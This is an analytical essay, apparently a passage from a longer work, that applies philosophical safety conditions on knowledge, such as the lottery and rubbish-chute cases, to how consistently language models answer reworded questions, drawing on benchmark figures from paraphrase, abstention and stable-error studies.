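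*The FACTS Leaderboard* also reports attempted accuracy, the share of attempted replies that are correct, separately from the share of questions that a model did not attempt. GPT-5's attempted accuracy was 64.3 percent, a conditional error of about 0.36. That figure covers many questions, each asked in one wording, so it measures how often GPT-5's answers were false, not how easily its correct answers could have been false. A conditional error of 0.5 across a whole test might come from a model that is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the other half, or from one that is right half the time on each question. The score bears on safety only if it is computed separately for each question that the model got right in the user's wording.

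### What became of GPT-4o's correct answers

Faghih and colleagues report the three labels separately for SimpleQA. For each model, the table gives the percentage of replies with each label, first for the original wordings and then for the paraphrases. The last column gives the conditional error calculated from these percentages across all questions.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Abstaining | Conditional error |
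|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.8 → 17.4 | 24.4 → 19.1 | 55.8 → 63.6 | 0.55 → 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 → 37.4 | 50.0 → 48.7 | 11.7 → 13.9 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7 → 15.2 | 79.9 → 79.5 | 4.4 → 5.3 | 0.84 → 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1 → 7.1 | 36.5 → 27.8 | 54.4 → 65.1 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.5 → 3.1 | 39.0 → 41.9 | 57.5 → 54.9 | 0.92 → 0.93 |

GPT-4.1 was right about twice as often as GPT-4o because it answered far more questions. About the same share of each model's answers was false. GPT-4.1-mini abstained only about 5 percent of the time with either kind of wording and was usually wrong.

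Paraphrasing made GPT-4o abstain more. It lost some correct answers, but its false answers fell by about twice as much. This could mean that GPT-4o became more cautious when the wording changed, and that hardly any of its correct answers turned into false ones. If so, its low agreement scores would not count against the safety of its correct answers.

The percentages don't support this conclusion, because they are net shifts, in which losses on some questions can cancel gains on others. The flip rates show more movement. For 31.9 percent of the questions that GPT-4o got right in the original wording, "correct" was no longer the most frequent label across the paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues describe these as correct answers that became incorrect, but by their definition the figure seems to include questions on which GPT-4o mostly abstained.

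GPT-4o answered 207 of the 1,046 questions correctly in their original wording. The majority label was no longer correct on 66 of those, and it became correct on 30 others. The majority label differed from the original label on 200 questions, so the remaining 104 must have moved between false answers and abstentions. The published totals aren't enough to determine how many of the 66 became false. The two invented sets of results below both match all of these totals.

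| From the original wording to the majority of paraphrases | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, still correct | 141 | 141 |
| Correct to false | 0 | 66 |
| Correct to abstaining | 66 | 0 |
| False to correct | 0 | 30 |
| False, still false | 170 | 122 |
| False to abstaining | 85 | 103 |
| Abstaining to correct | 30 | 0 |
| Abstaining to false | 19 | 1 |
| Abstaining, still abstaining | 535 | 583 |

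In result A, every correct answer that lost its majority was replaced by "I don't know". In result B, every one was replaced by a false answer, and for nearly a third of its correct answers, GPT-4o answered falsely in most or many of the other wordings. The truth is presumably somewhere between the two, but the number of the 207 answers that were safe depends heavily on which result is used.

GPT-4.1-mini had a lower flip rate: the correct answer lost its majority on 16.6 percent of the questions the model first got right. Because the model rarely abstained, most of those answers probably became false. GPT-4.1-mini may therefore have had as many close errors per correct answer as GPT-4o, whose flip rate was much higher.

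A table of transitions like the one above, with the real numbers, would show how many majorities changed from correct to false. It would still miss a false answer to one paraphrase when the other seven were answered correctly, because the majority would be correct. GPT-4o's replies got more than one label on 60.4 percent of the questions it had first answered correctly, but this published figure also doesn't show how many of the differing replies were false. It would be better to take each question the model first got right and count how many of its other replies were false and how many were abstentions. Anyone who has the labels can do this without querying the models again.

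### Whether an abstention shows ignorance

Models abstain for reasons besides lacking an answer, so it isn't safe to assume, as we have so far, that a model that abstains has no belief in that case.

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models logic problems whose correct answer was always either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5 percent of the time, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 points. When the researchers removed the option from the problems on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66 percent of them right.

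Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer but chose not to. The 66 percent overstates how often this is true, because a model that guesses between true and false will be right half the time. If the models solved some of these problems and guessed on the rest, they solved only about a third. Other evidence also suggests that some abstentions were not due to ignorance. In 40.6 percent of the abstentions, a separate program judged that the model's written reasoning had reached the correct verdict before the model answered "Unknown". Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

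These were reasoning problems, and the prompt contained all the necessary information. On multiple-choice questions, including science and medical exams, adding an "Unknown" option made little difference. Larger models in one family were also less affected than smaller ones. The experiment shows that a model can abstain on a question it can answer but, given these limits, it doesn't show that GPT-4o's abstentions on SimpleQA were of this kind.

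Other parts of a conversation can change how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports tests in which models answered from evidence after receiving a hint. With neutral evidence, a user who insisted on a claim raised the abstention rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss by 41.3 points. A confident statement in the assistant's own earlier turn lowered the rate for Google's Gemma by 31.9 points. The insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, which may explain part of the rise, since a model that can't confirm a claim may reply that it can't.

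Researchers' instructions affect how often a model abstains. The research organisation Epoch AI runs its own tests with the revised benchmark. The prompt in its *SimpleQA Verified* tells models that there is no penalty for being wrong and that a guess is more useful than "I don't know". Such a prompt will produce fewer abstentions than one that tells a model to admit when it doesn't know, even if the model has stored the same facts.

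One might hope to get around this by using a better test for ignorance than the model's own reply. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six methods that researchers use to decide whether a model knows an answer:

- reading the probability that the model assigned to its answer
- asking the model for a confidence score
- training a classifier on the model's internal activity
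- asking the model whether the answer it gave was correct
- asking the model whether it needs more information
- adding "none of the above" to the options and seeing whether the model picks it

Zhao and colleagues applied the methods to six open models, using multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and everyday situations. The methods often contradicted one another. For Mistral 7B on the everyday questions, the confidence score and the "none of the above" option led to the same verdict only 7 percent of the time, whereas two coin tosses would agree half the time. One method probably found ignorance on most questions and the other on few, since they report that these rates differed greatly between methods. The disagreement was partly due to how researchers set the cut-off between knowing and not knowing. Some of the automatically chosen cut-offs for confidence were so extreme that a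 method rejected or accepted almost every question, and replacing them with 0.5 made the verdicts from confidence scores more consistent.

A single method could also give different results when the prompt changed slightly. Zhao and colleagues measured the overlap between the questions on which a method found ignorance with the original prompt and those on which it did so with an altered one. They divided the number of questions in both sets by the number in at least one. For Mistral 7B on the academic questions, the "none of the above" method had an overlap of only 0.25 after the researchers shuffled the answer options, and the same after they added stray spaces or typing errors. So of the questions on which the method found ignorance with at least one version of the prompt, three quarters showed it with only one version. Overall agreement was still above 90 percent, because the model seldom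 picked "none of the above".

The usual summary score, which measures how well a method identifies the questions a model can't answer, didn't reflect such changes, much as the net shifts don't for GPT-4o. When Mistral judged its own answers, the score was 0.50 both before and after small changes to the prompt. But after the options were shuffled, the overlap between the sets of rejected questions was only 0.46.

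Zhao and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, and none of their six methods consists of checking whether a model says "I don't know" to an open question. Their results still make it hard to treat any single sign of ignorance, such as an abstention, as decisive. They cast doubt on inferring from an abstention that the model has no belief, but they don't undermine the claim that an abstention is not a false answer.

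Pressing a model to answer can also change its conditional error score. Suppose a model says "Canberra" eight times and "I don't know" twice, and a researcher repeats the two unanswered wordings with an instruction to give a best guess. If the model says "Canberra" both times, it probably had the answer all along. If it says "Sydney" both times, its conditional error rises from 0 to 0.2. Whether those two replies are close errors depends on whether they express beliefs or only guesses, and on whether users could easily have pressed the model in the same way. Researchers can at least report the results with and without the instruction, so that readers can see how much a low error score depends on letting the model abstain.

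## Correct on all wordings or on most

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" to eight wordings of a question and "Sydney" to two, and both false replies are real errors in close cases. Strong safety, which allows no close errors, implies that the model does not know the answer. Weak safety, which allows a few, may imply that it does. One might therefore propose that all-wordings accuracy measures strong safety and majority accuracy measures weak safety.

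Faghih and colleagues report both scores for GPT-4.1, in percent.

| Collection | Original wording | Majority | All wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 38.4 | 25.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 75.1 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 93.6 | 70.0 |

When the questions are reworded, GPT-4.1's score barely drops if it has to be correct on most wordings, but it drops by 13 to 24 points if it has to be correct on all of them. Among the questions with a correct majority, 35 percent on SimpleQA, 22 percent on TruthfulQA and 25 percent on GSM8K had at least one reply that was not correct. The two standards can give different results on these questions, although some of the replies that were not correct on SimpleQA and TruthfulQA were abstentions.

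Models that reason at length before answering show the same gap. In its reasoning mode, Qwen 3 32B solved all MATH-500 problems in the original wording but only 93.6 percent of them in every wording. On GSM8K, the corresponding figures were 95.4 and 71.1 percent. Faulty paraphrases may explain some of the GSM8K losses. The human annotators' verdicts suggest that 7.6 percent of the paraphrases are faulty, and if that rate is right, nearly half of the sets contain at least one.

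### A lottery ticket and a rubbish chute

Philosophers disagree about how many close errors to allow because two examples pull in opposite directions. Pritchard describes both.

Lottie has a ticket in a lottery with odds of a million to one. The draw has taken place, but she hasn't heard the result. She concludes from the odds alone that her ticket has lost, and she is right. Most people would say that she doesn't know it has lost. Luttie also has a losing ticket. She has no idea of the odds, but she reads the result in a reliable newspaper, and she seems to know that her ticket has lost. This is puzzling, because a newspaper probably misprints lottery numbers more often than one time in a million.

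Strong safety explains why Lottie doesn't know. Her ticket would have won if only a few coloured balls had fallen differently, so her belief is false in a close case. Weak safety can't explain why she doesn't know, because her belief is true in almost every close case. She also seems to have good reasons for her belief. According to *Safety lotteries and failures of the imagination*, the main argument for treating such beliefs as lucky is that nothing else seems to explain why they are not knowledge.

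The other example comes from Sosa. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his apartment building and, a few moments later, believes that it is in the basement. The chute is well maintained and has never failed. Ernie surely knows where the bag is. But the bag could have snagged on the way down, and if even one such case is close, strong safety implies that he doesn't know. Weak safety correctly allows that he does.

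Greco (2007), in *Worries about Pritchard's safety*, challenged Pritchard's response to the lottery problem, and Pritchard credits him as the first to put the dilemma to safety theorists. Zhao (2020), in *How to Play the Lottery Safely?*, sets out three versions of the safety condition from the debate. Each applies only to close cases where the person forms the belief by the same method.

- Strong: the belief is true in all close cases.
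- Weak: the belief is true in most close cases.
- Weighted: the belief is true in all very close cases and in most close cases.

Collin's (2018) *Towards an Account of Epistemic Luck for Necessary Truths* introduces safety through Pritchard's account of luck, with a formula that requires truth in "nearly all (if not all)" close cases. This wording doesn't resolve the dilemma, because it doesn't settle which standard applies. If "nearly all" is enough, Ernie knows but so does Lottie, and if "all" is required, neither does.

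The weighted version, which Pritchard adopted later, is meant to resolve this. A lottery win is very close, so Lottie's belief is unsafe. A misprint is further away, because someone would have to type the wrong number and several careful editors would have to miss it. If the chute is in good order, a snag is also further away, so both Luttie and Ernie can know.

Zhao objects that closeness doesn't explain the difference. Suppose Lottie believes before the draw that she will lose, and one of her numbers is 13. A few hours later, a chemical accident makes ball 13 swell until it no longer fits through the machine. For her to win, someone would now have to open the machine, notice the swollen ball and fix it. Winning is no longer a very close possibility, so on the weighted version her belief becomes safe. But Lottie has learned nothing, and it would be strange if everyone who had picked 13 came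 to know that they would lose.

In *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability*, Priest (2022) questions the comparison with the newspaper, arguing that reading the result adds to the evidence that one has lost, so Luttie's belief is no less probable than Lottie's. Suppose the newspaper misprints one result in a thousand. Luttie is wrong only if her ticket won and the newspaper misprinted the result, and the chance of both is about one in a billion. This weakens the argument that knowledge can't depend on probability. But it doesn't provide a usable threshold, because a threshold that separated these two beliefs would have to require an error rate below one in a million, which few ordinary beliefs would meet.

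One can also accept weak safety and say that Lottie knows. Zhao attributes this view to Sosa's later work. Sosa thinks people deny that Lottie knows because they confuse safety with sensitivity. Her belief is insensitive because she would still have believed that she had lost if she had won. Zhao replies that Ernie's belief is insensitive in the same way, since he would have believed that the bag was in the basement even if it had snagged. Yet hardly anyone denies that Ernie knows.

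Other critics doubt that any version can handle both examples. *Safety, Skepticism, and Lotteries* (2012) argues that a condition strong enough to explain Lottie's ignorance leads to scepticism. In *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries*, Zhao and Baumann (2020) argue that the problem threatens every current account that requires a belief to be stable across close cases. So even a score that perfectly matched strong or weak safety would match a standard that many philosophers reject.

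### Why a percentage is not enough

If both the strong and the weak versions have trouble, a researcher might instead set a threshold, such as 95 percent of wordings correct. But on Williamson's view, safety depends on how close the possible errors are, not on how probable they are.

His argument relies on the fact that small risks add up. If someone knows several things and correctly infers that they are all true, she should know that too. Now suppose a model answers 100 different questions, and each answer has an independent 98 percent chance of being true. With a threshold of 95 percent, a user could know each answer. But the chance that all 100 are true is only 13 percent, so by the same threshold she can't know that they are all true, although she inferred it from things she knew. Any threshold below 100 percent leads to this result if there are enough answers.

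Strong safety avoids this problem because, if each of the 100 answers is true in every close case, then all 100 are true together in every close case. Williamson accepts the surprising consequence that people can know a truth that was objectively improbable.

Weak safety has the same difficulty as a threshold. Suppose there are ten close cases, including the actual one, and three beliefs that are true in the actual case. Each belief is false in three of the other nine cases, and no two are false in the same case. Each is then true in seven of the ten cases, which is most of them. But all three are true only in the actual case, so someone who inferred that they were all true would have a belief that is false in nine of the ten.

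Meeting a threshold also does not guarantee that the answer is true, and a safe belief must be true in the actual case. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" to 19 wordings out of 20, but a user types the twentieth and gets "Sydney". The question still scores 95 percent, although the answer she received is false. A researcher who wants to know whether an answer was safe must therefore start with the answer the model actually gave.

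An error can also be improbable but close when random sampling is on. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of falsely replying "Sydney". The program uses random numbers to pick each reply, so only those numbers would have had to be different for the model to give the false one. That possibility seems as close as a lottery win. If it is, the model's answer is unsafe on both the strong and the weighted versions, however small the chance of "Sydney". The same would be true of nearly everything a chatbot says with sampling on, unless the software discards very unlikely words before choosing.

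Someone who finds this too sceptical can deny that every physically possible outcome is close. Quantum mechanics gives a dropped marble a tiny chance of passing through the floor, but we still know that it will land there. Williamson denies that such puzzles force us to choose between scepticism and giving up inference from several known premises. If he is right, a tiny chance of saying "Sydney" need not make the answer unsafe. Either way, the percentage alone doesn't determine whether the answer is safe.

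### Ten wordings or a hundred

A model can answer correctly in every wording a researcher tries and still fail strong safety, which covers every close case. Suppose a researcher asks a model, in ten wordings, whether ticket 34 will win a lottery with ten thousand tickets. The model says "no" each time, and the ticket loses. The model gets a perfect score for all-wordings accuracy, but its answer fails strong safety for the same reason as Lottie's belief, since the ticket could easily have won.

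Even if only the wording changes, the result depends on how many wordings the researcher tries. Suppose a model answers falsely on a share e of a question's ordinary wordings, and a researcher draws n wordings at random from that very large pool. The chance that none of the n answers is false is (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Share of wordings answered falsely | 10 wordings | 30 wordings | 100 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
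| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% |

A model with a 2 percent error rate will probably pass a test with ten wordings and fail one with a hundred. A model with a 10 percent error rate is also more likely to pass the ten-wording test than a model with a 2 percent error rate is to pass the hundred-wording test.

Scores from paraphrase sets of different sizes are hard to compare. The GSM8K sets averaged 8.44 paraphrases per question. The average fell to 4.37 when Faghih and colleagues kept only the paraphrases that a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, also classified as meaning the same as the original. Removing faulty paraphrases should raise all-wordings accuracy, but so should removing sound ones, because the tested model then has fewer chances to fail.

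Real errors are less evenly spread than the formula assumes. GPT-4.1 answered 89.7 percent of the GSM8K wordings correctly on average. If every reply had the same independent chance of error, the model would have answered all nine wordings correctly for only about 38 percent of the questions. The actual figure was 70 percent, so the errors must be concentrated on certain questions. This makes a perfect record somewhat better evidence, because the question is then probably one on which the model rarely fails.

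But errors may also be concentrated in certain kinds of wording. If a model goes wrong only when people write in slang, testing it on formal paraphrases won't reveal the problem, no matter how many are used.

The all-wordings test is better at refuting strong safety than at establishing it. One false answer to an ordinary wording, given on the same basis, shows that an answer is not strongly safe, but no number of correct replies can show that it is. An answer can still fail the test and be strongly safe, because the model may have abstained or the wording may have been too strange to count as close.

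### What a majority allows

A model can answer 49 of a hundred wordings falsely and still have a correct majority. Taken literally, "true in most close cases" allows this too, but philosophers who defend weak safety mean something much stricter. If Ernie's chute snagged 49 bags in every hundred, nobody would say that he knew his bag was in the basement.

Adding wordings makes majority accuracy more lenient. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60 percent of its wordings and falsely in the rest. With 11 wordings drawn at random, most of its answers will be correct about 75 percent of the time. With 101 wordings, that rises to about 98 percent. Adding wordings also makes this model more likely to fail a test that requires a correct answer to every wording.

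The share of false answers, by contrast, settles at 40 percent as the researcher adds wordings. Someone who accepts weak safety should therefore limit that share to, say, 5 percent rather than rely on a majority. With fewer than 20 wordings, a 5 percent limit allows no errors, because even one false answer would exceed it, so the weak standard is the same as the strong one. Williamson's argument shows that any particular limit is a convention, not a boundary between knowing and not knowing.

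Majority accuracy is better suited to a program that rewords each user's question ten times, puts every version to the model, and returns the most frequent answer. The basis of the returned answer is then the vote, so two replies of "Sydney" among ten are not errors on that basis if the program still returns "Canberra". An error would be a close case in which the vote produced the wrong answer, for example because the program had generated a different set of ten paraphrases. Voting might therefore produce safe answers from a model whose single replies are unsafe. To test that, a researcher would have to repeat the whole vote with new sets of wordings, because one correct majority doesn't show how a second vote would turn out.

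### No errors nearby and few further out

The weighted version of safety suggests a rule between requiring correct answers on all wordings and requiring them on most. Before running the test, a researcher could group the wordings by how close they are to the original and allow fewer errors in the closer groups.

Suppose there are 50 wordings of the question about Australia's capital. Twenty are ordinary ("What is the capital of Australia?"), twenty are less usual but clear ("Which city serves as Australia's seat of government?"), and ten are strange, with heavy slang or several spelling mistakes. The rule allows no false answers in the ordinary group, one in the less usual group and three in the strange group. Here are three invented models that never abstain.

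| Model | False, ordinary | False, less usual | False, strange | Share correct | Majority | All wordings | Graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 96% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 96% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 52% | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Models A and B have the same share of correct answers, so they get the same result under the majority rule and the same result under the rule that requires every wording to be answered correctly. Only the graded rule separates the model that failed on garbled questions from the one that failed on plain questions. It also rejects model C, which gave mostly correct answers but 24 false ones.

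The limits in this example are arbitrary, since Pritchard gives no numbers. The number of wordings tested also matters within the ordinary group. If a researcher draws 20 ordinary wordings at random and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. To bring that figure below 2 percent, the researcher would need about 150 wordings, again with no errors. The researcher should therefore choose the number of wordings in advance and report it with the result.

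Sorting the wordings by closeness is harder than counting them, because closeness is a relation between situations rather than between strings of letters. A user could easily have phrased her question in a completely different way with hardly anything else about the world changed, so a very different wording can still be close. If closeness were measured by how few letters differ from the user's question, the 32 wordings that Jacomy and Borra used for birth dates would all be very close. Their test would then cover part of the region where Pritchard allows no error, even though it covers little else.

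Researchers could instead rank wordings by how often people use them. Frequency is easier to measure, and it gives some idea of how easily a user could have typed a given wording. But this ranks wordings by probability, and an improbable case can still be close. Any particular misspelling, such as "captial", is rare but takes only one slip of the finger, much as a lottery win takes only a few balls falling differently. Ranking by frequency would put "captial" in the strange group, even though it is among the closest cases on Pritchard's account. Zhao complains that Pritchard judges closeness by intuition rather than by a principled measure, and a researcher who sorts wordings has the same problem.

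Ranking wordings by frequency also leads to a result like that of the swollen lottery ball. Suppose model B's two errors both came from common misspellings, and a phone company then releases a keyboard that corrects misspellings before a question is sent. The misspelled wordings become rare, so they move to the strange group and model B passes. It would be odd to say that the keyboard gave the model knowledge of Australia's capital, but less odd to say that users can now rely on the model's answer, because false answers have become rarer.

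Some researchers already grade what a model knows, though not by closeness. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, showed a model several different sets of example questions and answers before asking it each question. They used four grades:

- "highly known": with sampling off, the model was right after every set of examples
- "maybe known": with sampling off, it was right after some sets but not all
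- "weakly known": it was right only with sampling on, and only some of the time
- "unknown": it was never right

The top grade resembles the all-wordings test, except that the examples changed instead of the question. Calderon and colleagues' test for known facts combines the two standards by requiring a majority of correct replies on each of four questions. Both schemes are finer than a single pass mark, but neither gives more weight to a failure on an ordinary prompt than to one on a strange prompt.

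## Stable errors and truths that are stable by luck

Whether a model must be right in every wording or only in most of them matters only if its answers vary, and many don't. A stable error is a false answer that a model gives in all or nearly all wordings of a question, such as "Sydney" in all ten wordings of a question about Australia's capital. The model doesn't know the capital, because nobody can know something false. A researcher can exclude stable errors by counting only stable answers that are correct, as all-wordings accuracy does.

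Stable errors may still bear on knowledge. If a model is stably wrong on most questions of some kind, one may doubt whether it knows the few answers it gets right.

### Different wrong answers under one label

GPT-4.1-mini's failures on SimpleQA look very stable. It answered 79.9 percent of the questions incorrectly in their original wording. Faghih and colleagues report that only 22.6 percent of the questions it did not get right drew more than one label across the wordings, compared with 44.2 percent of those it did get right. These figures imply that when every reply to a question had the same label, that label was "correct" only 11 or 12 percent of the time. This is below the model's 15.7 percent accuracy on the original questions, so on this test a constant label indicated a slightly lower chance of a correct answer.

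On TruthfulQA the pattern was reversed. More than one label appeared on 48.3 percent of the questions GPT-4.1-mini missed and 30.1 percent of those it got right. When the label stayed the same, it was "correct" about 76 percent of the time, compared with 70.6 percent for the original questions.

The SimpleQA figures probably overstate how many stable errors the model made. A few of its failures were abstentions. More importantly, when a model switches from one wrong answer to another, both answers are labeled "incorrect", and hard questions have many possible wrong answers.

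For the mathematical collections, Faghih and colleagues compared the numbers themselves as well as the labels, which shows how much disagreement can be missed by comparing labels alone. The table gives the probability that two randomly drawn wordings lead to different results.

| Model and collection | By label | By value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B, GSM8K | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
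| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH-500 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

Each problem has one correct value, so the two measures can differ only when both replies are wrong. The last column is therefore the chance that two wordings get two different wrong numbers. Qwen 3 0.6B was wrong in 41.7 percent of the wordings on average. Subtracting half the label disagreement, which is the chance that the first reply is wrong and the second right, gives the chance that both are wrong, 0.417 − 0.115 = 0.30. So when both replies were wrong, the two numbers differed about 63 percent of the time (0.19 ÷ 0.30).

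By the same calculation, GPT-4.1's pairs of wrong replies differed only about a third of the time, though rounding makes that figure rough. Its errors were much rarer than Qwen's, but a larger share of them seem to have been stable.

For the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues report only labels, so we can't tell whether GPT-4.1-mini repeated the same false answer on many or few of the SimpleQA questions it missed.

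### A right answer among many stable errors

Suppose a model gives a birth year for each of a hundred minor painters and never changes an answer when the question is reworded. Twelve of the answers are correct, including 1843 for a painter called Holt. Does the model know when Holt was born?

There is a good case for saying no. As far as anyone can tell from the replies, the model produced Holt's year in the same way as the 88 wrong ones. The case resembles Tom's box of thermometers, in which a broken thermometer may give the same reading all day. Falcon-7B is a real example, since 19 of its 20 perfectly consistent dates were wrong. If safety counts every belief formed on the same basis, the answer about Holt is plainly unsafe, because the model already holds false beliefs on that basis in the actual situation. Hirvelä's account gives the same result, since a method that is right about one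 painter in eight isn't reliable about painters.

One argument for yes is that ordinary memory is patchy. A woman may know her sister's birthday and have the wrong date for most of her cousins. We still say she knows her sister's, because she learned it from years of parties and picked up the others from hearsay. Likewise, the model's training data may include Holt's birth year in hundreds of texts and the other painters' in none, in which case the model would be recalling Holt's and guessing the rest. Answer safety also supports yes, since when another painter was born is a different question.

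If the right answer and the wrong ones have different bases, the errors don't count against the right answer's safety. Two studies of what happens inside models provide evidence on whether the bases differ, but they support different conclusions.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined confident answers, defined as those whose words the model gave an average probability of at least 95 percent. In Mistral 7B, they looked at which word each layer of the network favoured. For both true and false answers, the final choice settled only in roughly the last 15 percent of the layers, and the two groups followed nearly the same course until then. This suggests that a shared process produces both kinds of answer. But the researchers selected both groups for high final confidence, which makes a resemblance more likely, and two different processes can look alike on one measure.

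*Too Consistent to Detect* examines questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its main reply and in all of 15 random samples. Its researchers trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to tell these repeated errors from correct answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the classifier's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.92 for errors that varied between samples. The AUROC for repeated errors rose to 0.87 when the classifier could also use the activity of a second model reading the same answer. So repeated errors do differ internally from correct answers, at least somewhat, though such classifiers may partly detect what correct answers tend to look like.

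A researcher who can't inspect the model's internals can still ask which group of questions the one about Holt belongs to. If Holt has a long encyclopedia article, and 95 percent of the model's stable answers about painters with long articles are true, then its mistakes about obscure painters give little reason to doubt that it knows the answer about Holt. They give a strong reason if that answer differs from the 88 errors only in being true.

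The choice of group can produce odd results, however. Huang and colleagues tested five models on 22,267 factual questions, before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. Before that training, 97 percent of Qwen3 8B's confident answers were correct. Afterwards it gave many more confident answers, and 74 percent of them were correct. Suppose both versions confidently give the right year for Holt. If we judge them by the group of confident answers, the first version seems to know the year, and it is doubtful that the second does. Yet the second may have stored the year just as well and recall it in the same way. It seems better to say that the extra training left the knowledge in place but made confidence a worse guide to it. The neighbouring errors would then give a user reason to doubt the answer, but they wouldn't help determine whether the model knows it.

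### Where stable errors come from

Stable errors can come from falsehoods that many people repeat. If enough writers call Sydney the capital of Australia, a model trained on their texts could learn this the same way it learns facts, and would still answer "Sydney" when the question is reworded.

The evidence that misconceptions are the main source of stable errors is weak. TruthfulQA consists of questions about popular misconceptions, so stable errors should be common there. But GPT-4.1 gave replies with more than one label on 54.2 percent of the questions it missed, compared with 22.7 percent of those it got right. Perhaps well-known myths attract corrections, so the training data contains both the myth and the correction, and the wording affects which one the model gives. Some of the changes were also between a false answer and an abstention.

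If stable errors came mainly from misconceptions in widely read texts, different models should also share them. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that they seldom do. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen repeated an error in every sample. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Llama model is five times larger and may have learned more of the right answers. The researchers leave the cause open and mention the later stages of training as another possibility.

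Huang and colleagues' results support that possibility. Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after chatbot training, and part of the increase remained when the researchers removed the usual chat formatting from the prompts. They also sampled ten new replies to each question that had drawn a confident error, and in 68.4 percent of cases all ten repeated the same false name. The errors were most concentrated among subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Few people hold any belief about such subjects, let alone a popular false one. The training seems to have taught the models to commit firmly to an answer whether or not they had one stored.

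A model can be confidently wrong even about something it has stored. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that when models gave false answers to questions they could otherwise answer correctly, 10 to 40 percent of those answers exceeded the researchers' threshold for certainty. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9 to 43 percent. These studies measured certainty or repeated the same question, so they don't establish that the errors would persist if the questions were reworded, although answers given with near certainty seem less likely to change.

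### A mayor re-elected by forty votes

An answer can be stable and true, and the model's answers to similar questions can be true as well, yet the answer may still be true by luck. Suppose a model's training texts end in March, when a woman called Brandt is mayor of a large town. In May she wins re-election by forty votes out of sixty thousand. In June a user asks the model who the mayor is. It answers "Brandt", as it would however the question was worded, and the answer is correct.

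The model would get a perfect score on any stability test. But if twenty-one of Brandt's voters had chosen her opponent, the opponent would now be mayor and the model would still say "Brandt". Its answer is unsafe for the same reason as the belief of the woman at the broken clock. The answer was fixed in March, and the facts later happened to match it. It is unsafe even without widening the condition to answer safety, because the belief that would have been false is the one the model actually has. It isn't safe under weak safety either, since a result that narrow might have gone the other way in about half of the close cases.

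Most people deny that Lottie knew her ticket had lost, even though the draw was over when she reached that conclusion. This counts against defending the model on the grounds that the election was over by June and so there was no longer any danger of error.

A better reply is that the problem is specific to this election. If Brandt had won by forty thousand votes, no close case would have a different mayor, and the model's answer would be safe, at least as far as the election goes. That seems right, since people who have been away for a few months know many things about home that could have changed but were never likely to. Yet the model gives exactly the same replies whether the margin was forty votes or forty thousand. Its answer is safe only with the larger margin, and rewording the question can't reveal this difference because it lies entirely with the voters.

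The defender could also say that the model's answer is about March, but the user asked who the mayor is now, and a plain "Brandt" answers that question. The reply "As of March, the mayor was Brandt" would be safe, and the model might well know it.

Researchers can't rerun the election, but they could ask the model about other towns that voted after March. If it keeps naming mayors who have since lost, its answers evidently don't depend on the results. These would be stable errors on neighbouring questions, and in this case they would be good evidence that the model's correct answer isn't knowledge, because we have every reason to think the model named Brandt in the same way.

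### Two mistakes that cancel out

In the second case, the fact could not easily have been different, but the training texts could easily have been. A minor composer was born on 12 May 1871. Her only biographer misread the parish register and wrote "21 May". The printer then accidentally swapped the digits, so the book says "12 May". Every website that mentions her took the date from the book. A model trained on those websites answers 12 May 1871 to all thirty-two wordings of the question in a test like Jacomy and Borra's, and the date is correct.

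If the printer had copied the manuscript correctly, the websites would give 21 May, and the model would give that date just as consistently. This possibility doesn't violate proposition safety, because the composer's date of birth is the same in every close case. It does violate answer safety if the basis of the answer includes how the model learned the date.

A defender could therefore insist on a narrower basis and ask only whether the network, now that training is finished, could easily go wrong. On this reply it couldn't, because it gives the right date for every ordinary wording of the question. But the same defence would apply to a person who memorised the date from the book. Her memory is fixed too, and she will answer "12 May" however anyone asks. Few people would say that she knows when the composer was born, since she has the right date only because the printer undid the biographer's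 mistake.

The defender might argue instead that the error is not a close enough possibility to make the belief unsafe. If a possible misprint were always enough, nobody would know anything from books. That worry is fair, but it concerns the ordinary case, in which the text is right and a misprint would take an unusual slip. In the composer case, the slip actually happened, and the error would have followed if the printer had done his job as usual, so it is hard to think of a closer possibility of error.

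The defender's remaining reply is to accept that the model's answer is safe but deny, for some other reason, that it is knowledge. The answer might, for example, match the register only by accident. Safety theorists can consistently give this reply, and already do about the prisoner and his coin. But the defender must then give up the claim that a stable correct answer is always knowledge.

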